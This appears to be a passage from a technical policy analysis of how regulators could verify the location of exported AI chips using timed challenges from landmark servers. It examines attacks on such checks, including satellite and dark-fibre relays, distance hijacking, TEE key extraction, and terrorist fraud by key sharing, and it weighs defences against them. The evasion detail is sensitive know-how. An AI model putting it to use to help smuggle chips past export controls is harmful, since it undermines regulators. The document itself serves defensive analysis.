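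How much this matters depends on which faster links exist. IAPS mentions laser links through satellites. Signals travel between satellites at vacuum speed, but they also have to go up and come back down. With a satellite 550 km high, halfway along the route, the round trip from Osaka would take about 10.3 ms to Yanji and 12 ms to Shanghai. Both are longer than 9.33 ms, even without the delay added by equipment at each end.

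The satellite would still beat straight fibre to Shanghai, which takes 13.6 ms. If a regulator accepted any reply under 13.6 ms because fibre could not reach Shanghai faster, a satellite relay would have 1.6 ms to spare. Holding the Tokyo chip to its usual 9.33 ms would remove that margin. The regulator should therefore set the deadline as close as ordinary network variation allows to the time an honest chip at the registered address needs to reply.

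Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would remove the need to consider satellites or radio links, but many honest chips would fail the check. IAPS experimented with real ping times and concluded that wrongful failures would be frequent, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

A short calculation shows why. Let *r* be the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted place, *x* the distance to an honest chip, and *v* the speed the regulator assumes. To rule out the restricted place, the reply must arrive within 2*r*/*v*. If the honest chip's traffic moves at the typical 133 km per millisecond, its reply takes 2*x*/133. The chip passes only if

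*x* < *r* × 133 / *v*.

At fibre speed, the chip can be up to two-thirds as far from the landmark as the nearest restricted place, but at vacuum speed only four-ninths as far. These figures also assume typical traffic, and some routes are slower. The average ping between Osaka and Tokyo covers only about 86 km per millisecond, so pinging a chip 400 km from the landmark can't quite rule out a city 1,360 km away.

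### Leased fibre

Studies of internet location checks have mostly assumed that the person being checked has no special connection. Gondree and Peterson, whom IAPS quotes, were unusually open about this assumption in their 2013 work on verifying where cloud companies store data. They wrote that their method assumed remote sites were not connected by a private network much better than the internet, and acknowledged that a company renting dark fibre might break that assumption.

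Dark fibre is cable that a telecoms company has laid but is not using. A customer can lease a strand and attach equipment at each end to get a direct line with no other traffic on it. IAPS estimates that a strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. It estimates that a line between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, in Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 per month, which implies 78 miles (about 125 km) of cable.

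A signal would need 1.25 ms to make the round trip on that cable. The two cities are about 100 km apart in a straight line, so a regulator who assumed that signals travel 100 km per millisecond would accept any reply that reached a Gdansk landmark within 2 ms. The owner could move the chip to Kaliningrad, connect it to Gdansk by dark fibre, and still have 0.75 ms left for the chip to compute its reply. If the regulator assumed fibre speed, the deadline would be 1 ms and the relay would fail.

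Dark fibre thus lets a relay beat a time limit based on ordinary traffic, but not one based on the speed of light in fibre. If the deadline has any slack, dark fibre lets the relay cover more distance in that time than an ordinary route would.

IAPS's two documents differ on how serious this is. The implementation plan says that attacks with dark fibre or satellite links need significant resources and specialised knowledge. The original report says that leasing a strand would probably not be very hard for a determined smuggler, and that many likely adversaries already have access to some dark fibre, so the extra cost would be negligible. The original report is more convincing, because location checks use so little bandwidth that one strand could serve a whole data centre. Even the highest cost estimate comes to $117 per chip per month when divided among 1,000 chips.

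Detecting the private line would be difficult. IAPS suggests using internet providers' records and traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes through. These could expose a strange route between the landmark and the owner's server in Gdansk, but the private line begins behind that server, where an outside observer's traceroute doesn't reach. IAPS lists detecting dark fibre among the questions for future research.

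Adding landmarks is a cheap and more dependable solution. IAPS very tentatively estimates that each server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, a new landmark costs at most $9,500 in its first year, while a year of dark fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk costs at least $93,600.

A closer landmark also makes it practical to assume vacuum speed. If a landmark in Tokyo received the chip's reply within 1 ms, the chip would have to be within 150 km, even if the signal had travelled at vacuum speed. No foreign territory is that close to Tokyo. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai would take at least 11.7 ms over any link.

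Gdansk is harder, because Kaliningrad is so close that the vacuum deadline would be only 0.67 ms, even with a landmark in the same city as the chip. The regulator can't safely relax the deadline to 1 ms, the figure for fibre, because microwave links over 100 km are common and their signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed of light. The extra third of a millisecond could be enough for a relay from Kaliningrad.

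## Distance fraud and distance hijacking: the owner cheats, alone or through bystanders

A relay has to carry each challenge to the real device before anyone can answer it, so it always adds distance and therefore delay. A dishonest prover can avoid that delay if it can answer before the challenge arrives. In this attack, called distance fraud, a distant prover acting alone makes the verifier believe it is nearby.

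Suppose the landmark in Osaka sends an empty ping every second and accepts any answer within 9.33 ms. The owner's server is in Shanghai, 6.8 ms away over straight fibre. If the server waits for each ping, its answer can't reach Osaka in less than 13.6 ms. But the owner can work out when the next ping is due, and the answer to an empty ping is also empty, so the server can send it early. If it sends the answer 4.27 ms before the ping reaches Shanghai, the landmark will receive it exactly 9.33 ms after sending the ping. An even earlier answer can make the server seem to be right beside the landmark.

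Sending the pings at irregular times makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. IAPS's plan counts only the fastest of several pings, so a server that sent a steady stream of answers would need only one to arrive just after a ping went out.

The remedy is to send the prover a number it can't guess and require a reply that depends on that number. Nobody can compute the correct reply before the number arrives, so the reply can come back only after a full round trip.

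The challenge has to be unpredictable. If the landmark used a counter or the date, the owner of a chip in Shanghai could have the chip sign next week's challenges today and store the replies on a server in Tokyo. Every signature would be genuine, and the Tokyo server could return each one in time.

The landmark must also issue the challenge, whoever starts the check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, could periodically ask exporters or users to start a check with the nearest landmark. This is safe as long as the user's message only opens the exchange, and the landmark then sends a fresh number of its own and times the reply.

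In protocols that exchange single bits, a prover that answers early can succeed by luck. Its odds in each round are the same as a relay attacker's, one-half under Brands and Chaum's protocol and three-quarters under Hancke and Kuhn's. Under Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover gets these odds in a different way from the relay attacker, because it knows both registers. In half the rounds the registers hold the same bit, so the challenge makes no difference, and in the other half the prover has to guess.

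A chip that runs only its maker's firmware doesn't answer a challenge before it arrives, so the owner can commit distance fraud only if the host can answer without the chip.

### Claiming a bystander's replies

A prompt reply to an unpredictable challenge shows that some device near the verifier received the challenge. In 2012, Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues described in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* how a distant prover can let an honest device near the verifier reply, then claim the reply as its own. They called this distance hijacking. The honest device follows its protocol, and its owner has no part in the fraud.

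Their example is a secure building with a mainframe that staff use over a wireless link. Anyone logging in must have a valid smart card and pass a distance-bounding test to show that they are inside. A thief with a stolen card sits in a van in the car park with a powerful antenna. The thief has no accomplice in the building, but honest employees inside have cards that take the same test.

In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the prover commits to a random string *M*, answers timed challenge bits, and finally signs a record of the exchange. If the building uses this protocol, the attack goes as follows.

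1. An employee's card commits to *M*. The thief lets the message through.
2. The mainframe sends its challenge bits and the employee's card answers them. The answers are quick, because the card is in the building.
3. The employee's card reveals *M* and signs the list of challenges and replies. The thief reads this message but stops the mainframe from receiving it.
4. The thief signs the same list with the stolen card's key and sends that instead.

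The commitment opens correctly, the replies match it, the times are short and the signature is valid, so the mainframe accepts the stolen card as being in the building. It had no cryptographic evidence of whose card was answering until the last message, so the thief could claim another card's replies for the stolen one.

Malladi and colleagues had already found a version of this attack and thought that putting the prover's identity into the signed message would stop it. Cremers and colleagues disagree, because a thief who signs with a stolen key can also put the stolen card's identity in the message.

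The attack requires the mainframe to miss or ignore the employee's signature. Over radio, the attacker may have to jam the signal. A data centre's owner can block the signature more easily, because the owner's router carries the messages and can drop that one.

Cremers and colleagues examined 19 published protocols and found attacks on 10, including all three versions of Brands and Chaum's. As far as they knew, other researchers had reported only two of these attacks before. They found no attack on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, where the replies come from a key that the prover shares with the verifier. A bystander's card has a different key, so it gives different replies.

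### Putting the prover's identity into the timed phase

One repair combines the prover's identity with each reply by flipping the reply bits wherever the identity number has a 1, but it is weak when two identity numbers differ in only a few places. If they differ in *k* bits, the cheat can let the bystander's other bits through and guess the *k* that differ, with a (1/2)*ᵏ* chance of success, or one in eight when *k* is 3.

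Another defence is to encrypt everything outside the timed phase, so that the cheat can't read the bystander's messages. The cheat can defeat this by posing as a verifier. The bystander opens an encrypted connection to the cheat and sends its commitment, which the cheat passes to the real verifier over a separate encrypted connection. The timed phase has no encryption, so the bystander answers the real verifier's challenge. It then sends its signed record to the cheat, who signs the same data and forwards it to the real verifier. IAPS's plan also uses encrypted connections with certificates at both ends, but these would help only if the chip refused to run the test with anyone except a genuine landmark.

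Cremers and colleagues propose two repairs that work. In one, explicit linking, the prover hashes its identity and *M* together, and uses that hash instead of *M* to flip the challenge bits. Changing one bit of the identity changes the whole hash unpredictably, so a dishonest prover can't pass off a bystander's replies as its own.

Implicit linking does not change the replies, but it has the prover commit to its identity and *M* together. If the cheat forwards the bystander's commitment, that commitment will open to the bystander's identity. To make a new commitment under its own identity, the cheat would need *M*, which the bystander keeps secret until the timed phase is over.

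Neither repair adds a message or a cryptographic operation. The researchers used a formal model to prove that explicit linking stops the attack on Brands and Chaum's protocol. Their proof for implicit linking also assumes that the verifier can't receive its own transmissions. If it could, a dishonest prover could, for example, commit to a string of zeros, which would make the correct reply to every challenge the challenge itself. The verifier would then accept an echo of its own signal as an instant answer.

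Even a sound protocol can fail if nearby devices also run a carelessly designed one. Suppose some honest devices have a mode, perhaps for debugging, in which whoever acts as verifier supplies the bits they reply with. A cheat could run Hancke and Kuhn's protocol with the real verifier, load the resulting registers into one of those devices and let that device answer. The two protocols don't need to share any keys, but their timed phases must be compatible. A chip maker that adds a location check should therefore make sure no test mode lets an outsider choose the chip's timed replies.

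Using several verifiers doesn't solve the problem either. A cheat can borrow one bystander's distance from the first verifier and a different bystander's distance from the second, and appear to be at a point where there is no device. Cremers and colleagues found that a location protocol by Chiang and colleagues was open to hijacking even though its designers had proved it optimal. The proof established that some device had to be at the claimed position, but relied on Brands and Chaum's protocol to establish which one.

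### A host in Tokyo and a GPU in Shanghai

In a data centre, a bystander could be another AI chip. Suppose a company has one registered chip in Tokyo and has secretly moved a second one to Shanghai. The Tokyo chip answers the landmark's challenge, and the company sends the record of that exchange to Shanghai for the other chip to sign. If the Shanghai chip will sign any record that its host supplies, it passes the location check. The Tokyo chip could answer for hundreds of other chips in the same way. If it needs 10 microseconds for each reply, it can answer 100 challenges in a millisecond, so challenging all the chips at once wouldn't expose the fraud.

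Implicit linking prevents this, provided the chip itself enforces it. Each chip would generate its own *M*, commit to it together with its identity, and sign only records of exchanges it took part in. An ordinary attestation function isn't enough if it signs a statement containing any number the host supplies, because the host could use that number to represent someone else's exchange.

The company may not need the Tokyo chip. In IAPS's plan, the first landmark gives the chip's network address to the others so that they can ping it, but pings to that address reach the host. If the host can answer them without the GPU, it could stay in Tokyo while the GPU signed from Shanghai.

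Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data from the operator of the machine processing it, does connect the two more closely. Intel explains that a GPU is not a complete trusted environment on its own, so it works with a confidential virtual machine, a protected part of the host that the host's operating system can't read. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange keys and encrypt the data they send each other, and software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation.

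The key exchange shows which GPU the virtual machine is communicating with, but not how far away it is. Encryption works just as well over a long link, as long as the connection tolerates the delay. The pairing isn't permanent either. One attack that Gu and colleagues say Nvidia's design must withstand is an operator detaching a GPU from one virtual machine and assigning it to another. The owner of a GPU in Shanghai might therefore connect it to the Tokyo host only during a check, and use it with a local host the rest of the time.

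The table compares four ways of dividing the work.

| What answers the timed challenge | What the GPU signs | Can a Tokyo host stand in for a Shanghai GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| The host, with an empty message | A separate proof of identity | Yes |
| The host, with bits that it chose | A record that the host supplies | Yes |
| The host, after exchanging keys with the GPU | An attestation that the host checks | Yes, unless the host also times the GPU |
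| The GPU, with a secret that it generated | Its own record of the exchange | No, the reply takes at least 21.6 ms |

The last arrangement is the strongest because the landmark's clock covers the whole route, including the link between host and GPU.

If the GPU can't answer quickly enough for that, the host's protected software could time the GPU separately. The GPU can be no farther from the landmark than the landmark-to-host distance plus the host-to-GPU distance. If the landmark places the host within 933 km and the host gets the GPU's reply within 10 microseconds, then at fibre speed the GPU must be within 1 km of the host, and so within 934 km of the landmark. But the regulator then has to trust the software and clock of a host that the suspect owns.

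*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying the GPU without the manufacturer's keys, by combining network timing with a fingerprint measured from the hardware. The combination is meant to stop a nearby proxy from answering for a distant GPU. In one test, 167 landmarks placed an Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The paper recommends the certificate for cooperative hosts, which is a serious limitation when the host may be a smuggler. The certificate would then be useful only if the host couldn't collect a fingerprint from a distant GPU and attach it to its own network replies.

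### The cuckoo attack

Security researchers had already met a similar problem in ordinary computers. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a user, Alice, who wants to know whether her computer is free of malicious software before she types in a password. The computer contains a TPM, which can sign a statement of which software is running, and Alice has a trustworthy device that can check the statement.

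Malicious software on Alice's computer forwards the gadget's request to the attacker's computer. That computer runs the approved software and has a genuine TPM, so it returns a valid statement. Alice's gadget accepts the statement, and the malicious software captures her password. Parno calls this a cuckoo attack.

The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help, because it shows only that the statement came from some genuine TPM. Parno expressed the situation in formal logic and derived the contradiction that Alice should both trust the computer and not trust it. He traced this to a single assumption, that a computer contains a given TPM if it claims it does.

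Parno ruled out timing as a defence on the hardware of the day. A TPM took half a second or more to identify itself, with wide variation between models, and light could go round the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed a signature. The Intel TPM timed for *TPM-Attest* was no faster. Disconnecting the computer from the network wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker who had extracted the key from their own TPM could give it to the malicious software, which could then answer without outside help.

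Parno's solutions give Alice a reliable way to find out which TPM is in her machine. The manufacturer could add a port that connects directly to the TPM, or print a code derived from the TPM's public key on the computer's case. A printed code is cheap, but Parno notes that someone could cover or replace it. The men accused of putting serial-number stickers on dummy servers allegedly exploited the same weakness.

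Alice can see where her computer is but doesn't know whose key produced the response. A regulator checking exported chips has the reverse problem. It could use a register of every chip's public key to identify the key, but it can't see where the chip is. The register would stop an owner from substituting a different chip's attestation, but not from presenting the right chip's attestation through a machine in the wrong place.

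### ProximiTEE

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) studies the same attack on Intel's SGX, which runs a program in an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the computer can't read. Before sending secrets to an enclave, a customer asks for an attestation that the enclave is running the right program. Malicious software on the intended computer can redirect this request to a computer that the attacker physically controls, and the customer's secrets then go there too.

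*Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, 2023) argues that redirection makes an attacker more powerful. For instance, someone who has only managed to install software on a company's server can't open its case, but after redirecting the attestation to a machine at home, they can do whatever they like to the hardware. Redirection had seemed tolerable for years because the secrets would still arrive in a genuine enclave running the approved program, and the enclave was supposed to protect them on any machine.

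ProximiTEE addresses this by adding a proximity check to the attestation, so the customer learns whether the enclave is both genuine and physically close to the intended machine. An enclave runs on the computer's main processor, so it can answer a timed challenge without the delay of a slow security chip like Parno's TPM. For accelerators, a similar check would cover the link between the host and the GPU, which a landmark in another city can't measure separately.

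### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They had physical possession of the servers and used equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, the researchers could sign a false statement that any program was running under Intel's protection.

They then turned to a service that combines Intel's protection with Nvidia's, and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications accepted it, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model. Both appeared to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing but had no protection.

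The GPU attestation in this attack was genuine, and the researchers didn't report extracting a key from the GPU. They had broken the host's attestation instead. The customer relies on the host's protected software to report which GPU it is using, and can't trust that report if the host's attestation can be forged.

This matters for any location check that times the host and trusts it to identify the GPU. A smuggler would have unlimited physical access to the host, and could use TEE.fail to make a server in Tokyo report a GPU that isn't there. The attack couldn't bring a reply from Shanghai to Osaka within 9.33 ms, because it doesn't make signals travel faster. If the GPU itself has to answer the timed challenge using its own secret, a forged statement from the host doesn't help the owner.

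### Vendor responses and later changes

According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings. Intel's 28 October security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them an update can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors.

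The manufacturers' position is defensible for cloud computing, where customers can choose a provider whose physical security they trust. It does little to reassure an export regulator, because whoever controls access to the building may be the smuggler.

Chuang and colleagues report that, since the disclosure, operators of some services have been adopting ways to confirm that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. They want proof of location because they can no longer rely on the hardware to keep its keys from whoever holds it. But a location check for AI chips itself relies on the chip to keep its keys from its holder.

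*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains why an attestation alone is no substitute. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so the engineer could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a specific processor. The scheme is voluntary, and according to the post, Intel had not yet released the tools for it. Even when the scheme works, the regulator has to trust the operator's signature. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company, but not for an unknown reseller's customer.

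*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), an internet draft from July 2026, addresses mismatched hosts and GPUs. It defines a joint attestation for an Intel confidential virtual machine and the Nvidia GPUs it uses in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A verifier checks that the components are cryptographically bound together before anyone sends them secrets, which should prevent an attacker from swapping in a different component. This protection depends on the secrecy of Intel keys that Chuang and colleagues showed how to extract. A host in Tokyo could also be correctly bound to a GPU in Shanghai, so the GPU itself would still need to answer a landmark's timed challenge.

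## Terrorist fraud: the owner lends help but not the key

In terrorist fraud, a prover who is too far away to pass the test helps an accomplice near the verifier pass it in the prover's name. Once the help stops, the accomplice must be no better able to pass alone than before.

*Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats*, by Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade, gives the example of someone who wants to let a friend open his locker once, but not again. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, describes a convict under house arrest who can't remove an electronic ankle bracelet. The convict leaves home wearing it, while an accomplice stays beside the monitoring equipment and answers in its place.

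The definition of terrorist fraud doesn't let the prover share its key, because a verifier recognises a prover only by its key. If the accomplice had a copy, no protocol could tell the two apart. Every protocol would then be open to terrorist fraud, which, as *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) points out, would make the definition trivial. Mitrokotsa, Onete and Vaudenay, in *Mafia Fraud Attack against the RČ Distance-Bounding Protocol*, therefore rule out disclosing the key.

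In mafia fraud, the prover isn't colluding with the attacker, so the attacker can get only the replies the prover would give a genuine verifier. In terrorist fraud, the prover can also compute secrets specifically for the accomplice and send them in advance. An accomplice who has the key can pass the check at any time without further help.

### Handing over both registers

In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover uses its key to compute two fresh registers, and each challenge bit selects the register that supplies the reply. Vaudenay's *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* uses this protocol to show how easy terrorist fraud can be.

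1. The accomplice passes the opening nonces between the verifier and the distant prover. No clock is running yet.
2. The prover computes both registers and sends them to the accomplice.
3. The verifier begins the timed phase. The accomplice already holds both possible replies to every challenge, so it answers immediately.

The accomplice always passes, however many rounds there are. For 80 rounds, the prover has to send only 160 bits, and it can send them from the other side of the world because the timing hasn't started yet. The bits don't reveal the key, since a pseudorandom function produced them, and the next run will use new nonces and therefore new registers.

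Brands and Chaum's protocol is equally vulnerable, because the prover can share its committed string and sign later. Avoine and colleagues give the attack a success probability of 1 against either protocol. Brelurut and colleagues surveyed 42 protocols and found new attacks of this kind on 11 of them.

### Making help reveal the key

In 2005, Bussard and Bagga proposed building the prover's long-term key into the two registers. The first register held a random one-time key, and the second held the long-term key encrypted under it, so a prover who gave away both registers would also give away the long-term key.

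Their protocol also needed public-key operations, which *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) describes as too demanding for low-cost RFID tags. Reid and colleagues published a simpler version in 2007. In 2008, Kim and colleagues developed it into the Swiss-Knife protocol, which they designed to resist mafia, distance and terrorist fraud.

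In both later protocols, the first register is a string *a* that the prover computes afresh for each run. The second is *a* combined with the long-term key *x* by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which flips a bit of *a* wherever *x* has a 1:

*R*⁰ = *a*, *R*¹ = *a* ⊕ *x*.

If *x* is 1011 and *a* is 0110, the registers are 0110 and 1101. They differ in the first, third and fourth places, which are the places where *x* has a 1. In an honest run, the prover reveals only one bit from each pair, and because *a* looks random, that bit gives no information about *x*.

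A prover who wants to keep *x* secret can give the accomplice just one register. The accomplice then has a three-in-four chance of answering correctly in each round, the same as a relay attacker against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the same success probability for Swiss-Knife, (3/4)ⁿ over *n* rounds, which is well above (1/2)ⁿ, the best a protocol can achieve.

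Holding back only a few bits doesn't work either. Suppose the key has 128 bits, and the prover sends both registers but leaves out one bit from each of ten pairs. The accomplice passes about one time in 18. It also learns 118 bits of the key. It can find the other ten by trying all 1,024 combinations and checking which one would have produced the registers it received.

### Attacks on the defence

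Building the key into the replies puts honest provers at risk. Vaudenay describes an attack on the simple XOR scheme in which an attacker between an honest tag and its reader flips one challenge bit on its way to the tag and passes on everything else unchanged. The tag then replies from the wrong register. If the reader still accepts, both registers must hold the same bit in that position, so that bit of the key is 0; if the reader rejects, the bit is 1. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole key.

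Swiss-Knife prevents this by having the tag end with a code computed from its key and every challenge it received. If an attacker has altered a challenge, the code won't match the reader's record, whatever the key bit is. A protocol can also divide the key among three possible replies instead of two, so that learning any two of them reveals nothing about the key. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* reports that Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin found two shares insufficient and recommended three.

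Peris-Lopez and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could still extract a Swiss-Knife key if the tag's nonces were short enough to repeat. A repeated nonce produces the same registers, so if the reader sends a 0 at some position in one run and a 1 there in the other, the eavesdropper sees both bits of that pair and can compute the key bit. With 32-bit nonces, a repeat becomes as likely as not after about 77,000 runs. An AI chip could easily use 256-bit nonces, which would remove this problem.

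Gerhard Hancke, co-author of the Hancke–Kuhn protocol, found a weakness that longer nonces don't fix. Radio links are noisy, so a reader has to tolerate some wrong replies. Suppose there are 256 rounds and the reader allows 25 errors. The prover gives the accomplice both registers, but first flips one bit in each of 25 pairs. The accomplice then makes at most 25 mistakes, so on a clean link it always passes. Combining the registers gives it a version of the key with 25 wrong bits in unknown places. There are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose those places, far too many to try.

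This matters less for a landmark. Network equipment detects damaged packets, and the landmark can repeat a failed exchange with a fresh challenge, so it can require every bit to be correct.

Bussard and Bagga's original protocol has a different flaw, which Avoine and colleagues describe in their survey. The verifier checks that the commitments to the register bits combine into a value tied to the prover's key. An accomplice can commit to nearly all the bits at random, then adjust the last commitment so that the combined value is correct. It can't open that last commitment, but the verifier asks it to do so only half the time. The distant prover completes the untimed proof without revealing its key, so the fraud succeeds with probability one-half.

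### What counts as lasting help?

Hancke's attack leaves the accomplice with most of the key but no way to use it. Whether the prover has given away too much depends on how one defines terrorist fraud, and Avoine and colleagues found little consensus on the definition. Vaudenay points out an underlying difficulty, which is that showing a protocol is vulnerable requires both an attack and a proof that the accomplice learns nothing useful from it.

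The table gives the main definitions in simplified form. Dürholz and colleagues proposed SimTF, and Fischlin and Onete proposed GameTF. Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay defined collusion fraud, and Vaudenay later added soundness. The last definition comes from *Post-Collusion Security and Distance Bounding* (Mauw, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

| Definition | A protocol is resistant if successful help has this consequence |
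|---|---|
| Common informal view | The accomplice can work out the key |
| SimTF | The accomplice can later pass alone at least as often as it did with help |
| GameTF | The accomplice can later do better than the best mafia fraud |
| Collusion fraud | After one or more helped runs, an attacker can impersonate the prover with at least a stated probability |
| Soundness | The key can be reconstructed from what the nearby parties saw in several successful runs |
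| Post-collusion security | Someone can falsely pass in a later run without further help |

SimTF is so strict that almost no existing protocol satisfied it. Fischlin and Onete designed one that did by adding a back door. Anyone who knows a string close to one of the prover's two keys has a chance of passing without the other, so an accomplice who has received help always keeps some chance of passing. But an attacker who has had no help can guess a string and try the same back door. Vaudenay calculated the effect for a verifier that requires 90 per cent of replies to be correct. With 144 rounds, the back door raises a mafia fraudster's chance of success from 1 in 2⁸⁰ to about 1 in 260,000, and bringing that chance back down takes 724 rounds.

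GameTF has the opposite problem. Fischlin and Onete modified Swiss-Knife to use one key for linking the registers and another for the final code, and claimed to prove that the modified protocol met GameTF. Vaudenay found that a prover could hand over both registers and reveal only the linking key. The accomplice would pass that run but gain only a negligible advantage later, because it couldn't compute the final code. He concluded that either the proof was wrong or the definition gave too much weight to that advantage.

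The definition of collusion fraud lets the accomplice collect information over several runs. SKI, the EPFL group's family of protocols, relies on this. Each successful fraud reveals one bit of information about the long-term key, so a prover with a 128-bit key would have to help about 128 times before the accomplice had the whole key. If a landmark checked a chip once a month, that would take more than ten years. A protocol can therefore meet a formal definition of resistance and still let a smuggler cheat for a chip's whole working life.

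Some of these definitions imply others. Brelurut and colleagues show that any protocol resistant to collusion fraud also resists terrorist fraud. They also show that a prover who can commit distance fraud alone can commit terrorist fraud, because an accomplice only has to relay the prover's early replies. Avoine and colleagues report that soundness implies resistance to collusion fraud for certain settings, but that GameTF and the stronger form of SimTF can't be ranked against each other.

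A protocol has post-collusion security if the verifier can trust results from runs that begin after the collusion has ended. A dishonest prover would have a similar concern. For instance, a student who lends a friend a campus card wants to know whether the friend can still get in after returning it. Mauw and colleagues used automated proof software to check more than 25 protocols, including Mastercard's PayPass and NXP's MIFARE Plus. They confirmed attacks on the commercial protocols and proposed repairs.

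The accomplice can keep passing the check without the key. *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol* (Avoine, Bultel and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol in which the prover opens each run with an encrypted, signed message containing two random strings, then computes its timed replies from these strings and a fresh number from the verifier. A prover who gives the accomplice both sets of replies also reveals both strings. The accomplice can then replay the opening message in later runs and answer correctly every time.

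### Why the deterrent fails for AI chips

Under every definition in the table, a protocol is resistant if helping an accomplice has lasting consequences. This assumes that the prover will suffer those consequences, but in a location check the regulator does. If a smuggler gives a server in Tokyo the lasting ability to answer for a chip in Shanghai, the protocol has worked as designed, and the regulator will keep receiving false reports.

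A cardholder has good reason not to share the key to a bank account with an accomplice, who might spend the money. A smuggler loses little by sharing a key used only to report a chip's location, and would rather share it, because the accomplice could then pass every check without further help.

*Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties* (2013) considers an extreme case where each key works for only one successful run. A prover has a reason to withhold a key only while it protects something the prover values, and after that run the prover can publish the key without losing anything. The usual definition of terrorist fraud therefore no longer fits, and the paper modifies it.

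A company that secretly moves a chip from Tokyo to Shanghai can use its own server in Tokyo as the accomplice. A friend with a locker key might come back and steal something, but the company doesn't have to worry about that with its own server.

The defence can also do harm, because it was designed for provers who already know their own keys. An AI chip's owner doesn't know the key, and can only relay messages as long as the key and registers stay secret. If a firmware flaw exposed the registers but not the key, an owner facing Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would have to read a new pair of registers from the real chip for every check, and a firmware update could stop this. But the first pair of Swiss-Knife registers would give the owner the long-term key, which the owner would still have after the flaw was fixed. AI chips are therefore safer with registers that don't reveal the key.

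### Giving the owner something to lose

A regulator could try to restore the deterrent by using the same key for something the owner values, such as the attestations that customers of confidential computing already rely on. If a cloud provider's location key also signed those attestations, anyone with a copy of the key could impersonate the provider's chip and trick customers into sending data to another machine. That would worry a company that sells confidential computing, but not a smuggler who uses the chips to train its own models.

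Requiring the key for warranty claims would probably not deter the owner of a smuggled chip from sharing it. An accomplice with a copy might claim a replacement chip in the owner's name, but the owner can hardly send a smuggled chip back for repair and has probably already given up on the warranty.

Firmware updates have more lasting value. The manufacturer could encrypt each update so that only a chip with the right key could install it. But an owner who shared the key would still get updates, because two machines can use the same file. To stop the updates, the manufacturer would have to discover the copied key and cut it off. Even then, the chip would keep running its old firmware, which might have a known flaw that made its other secrets easier to extract. An honest owner whose key had been stolen would lose updates too.

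An operating licence would give the owner a stronger reason to pass the location check. The chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, which the manufacturer would issue only after a successful check. But the licence wouldn't by itself penalise sharing the key, because the server in Tokyo could pass the check, collect the licence and forward it to Shanghai. To penalise sharing, the manufacturer would have to detect that two devices were using one key and refuse to renew the licence. A network fault or a failed landmark could also shut down honest customers' working chips, and some governments might refuse to buy hardware that a foreign company could switch off.

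The closest equivalent to a bank card would be a cash deposit. The buyer would deposit money for each chip, and anyone who could prove they had the chip's key would receive part of it. The regulator would stop accepting the key and keep the rest of the money, so that a smuggler couldn't recover its full deposit by claiming the reward itself. This could deter even a company that used its own server as the accomplice, because any employee or technician with access to that server could copy the key and claim the reward. The deposit would have to be large compared with the profit from smuggling a chip. It would also give thieves a reason to extract keys from chips in honest data centres, whose owners would then lose their deposits because of a weakness in the manufacturer's hardware.

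## What a key that cannot leave the chip proves

A deposit gives the owner a reason not to share a chip's key. If the key can't leave the chip, the owner can't share it, and a timed reply supports a firm conclusion about where the chip is. The argument has five premises.

1. Only the registered chip can use its key.
2. The landmark's challenge is fresh, and nobody could have predicted it.
3. The timed reply depends on the key as well as on the challenge.
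4. The landmark's clock is accurate, its recorded position is correct, and it reports its measurements honestly.
5. No signal travels faster than light.

Suppose the Osaka landmark receives a correct reply 9.33 ms after sending a challenge. Apart from a negligible chance of guessing it, producing that reply requires both the challenge and the key, which only the chip can use. So the challenge must have reached the chip and its reply must have returned within 9.33 ms. Light travels 2,800 km in that time, so the chip was within 1,400 km of Osaka when it replied, no matter who carried the messages or what route they took.

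The reply can also depend on the key indirectly, through a temporary secret that the chip authenticates with a signature, as long as nothing outside the chip has that secret while the reply is being timed.

The table shows how the owner of a chip in Shanghai could exploit a false premise.

| False premise | How the owner could make the chip appear to be in Tokyo |
|---|---|
| Only the chip can use its key | Give a server in Tokyo a copy of the key |
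| Nobody can predict the challenge | Have the chip answer future challenges now, and store the replies in Tokyo |
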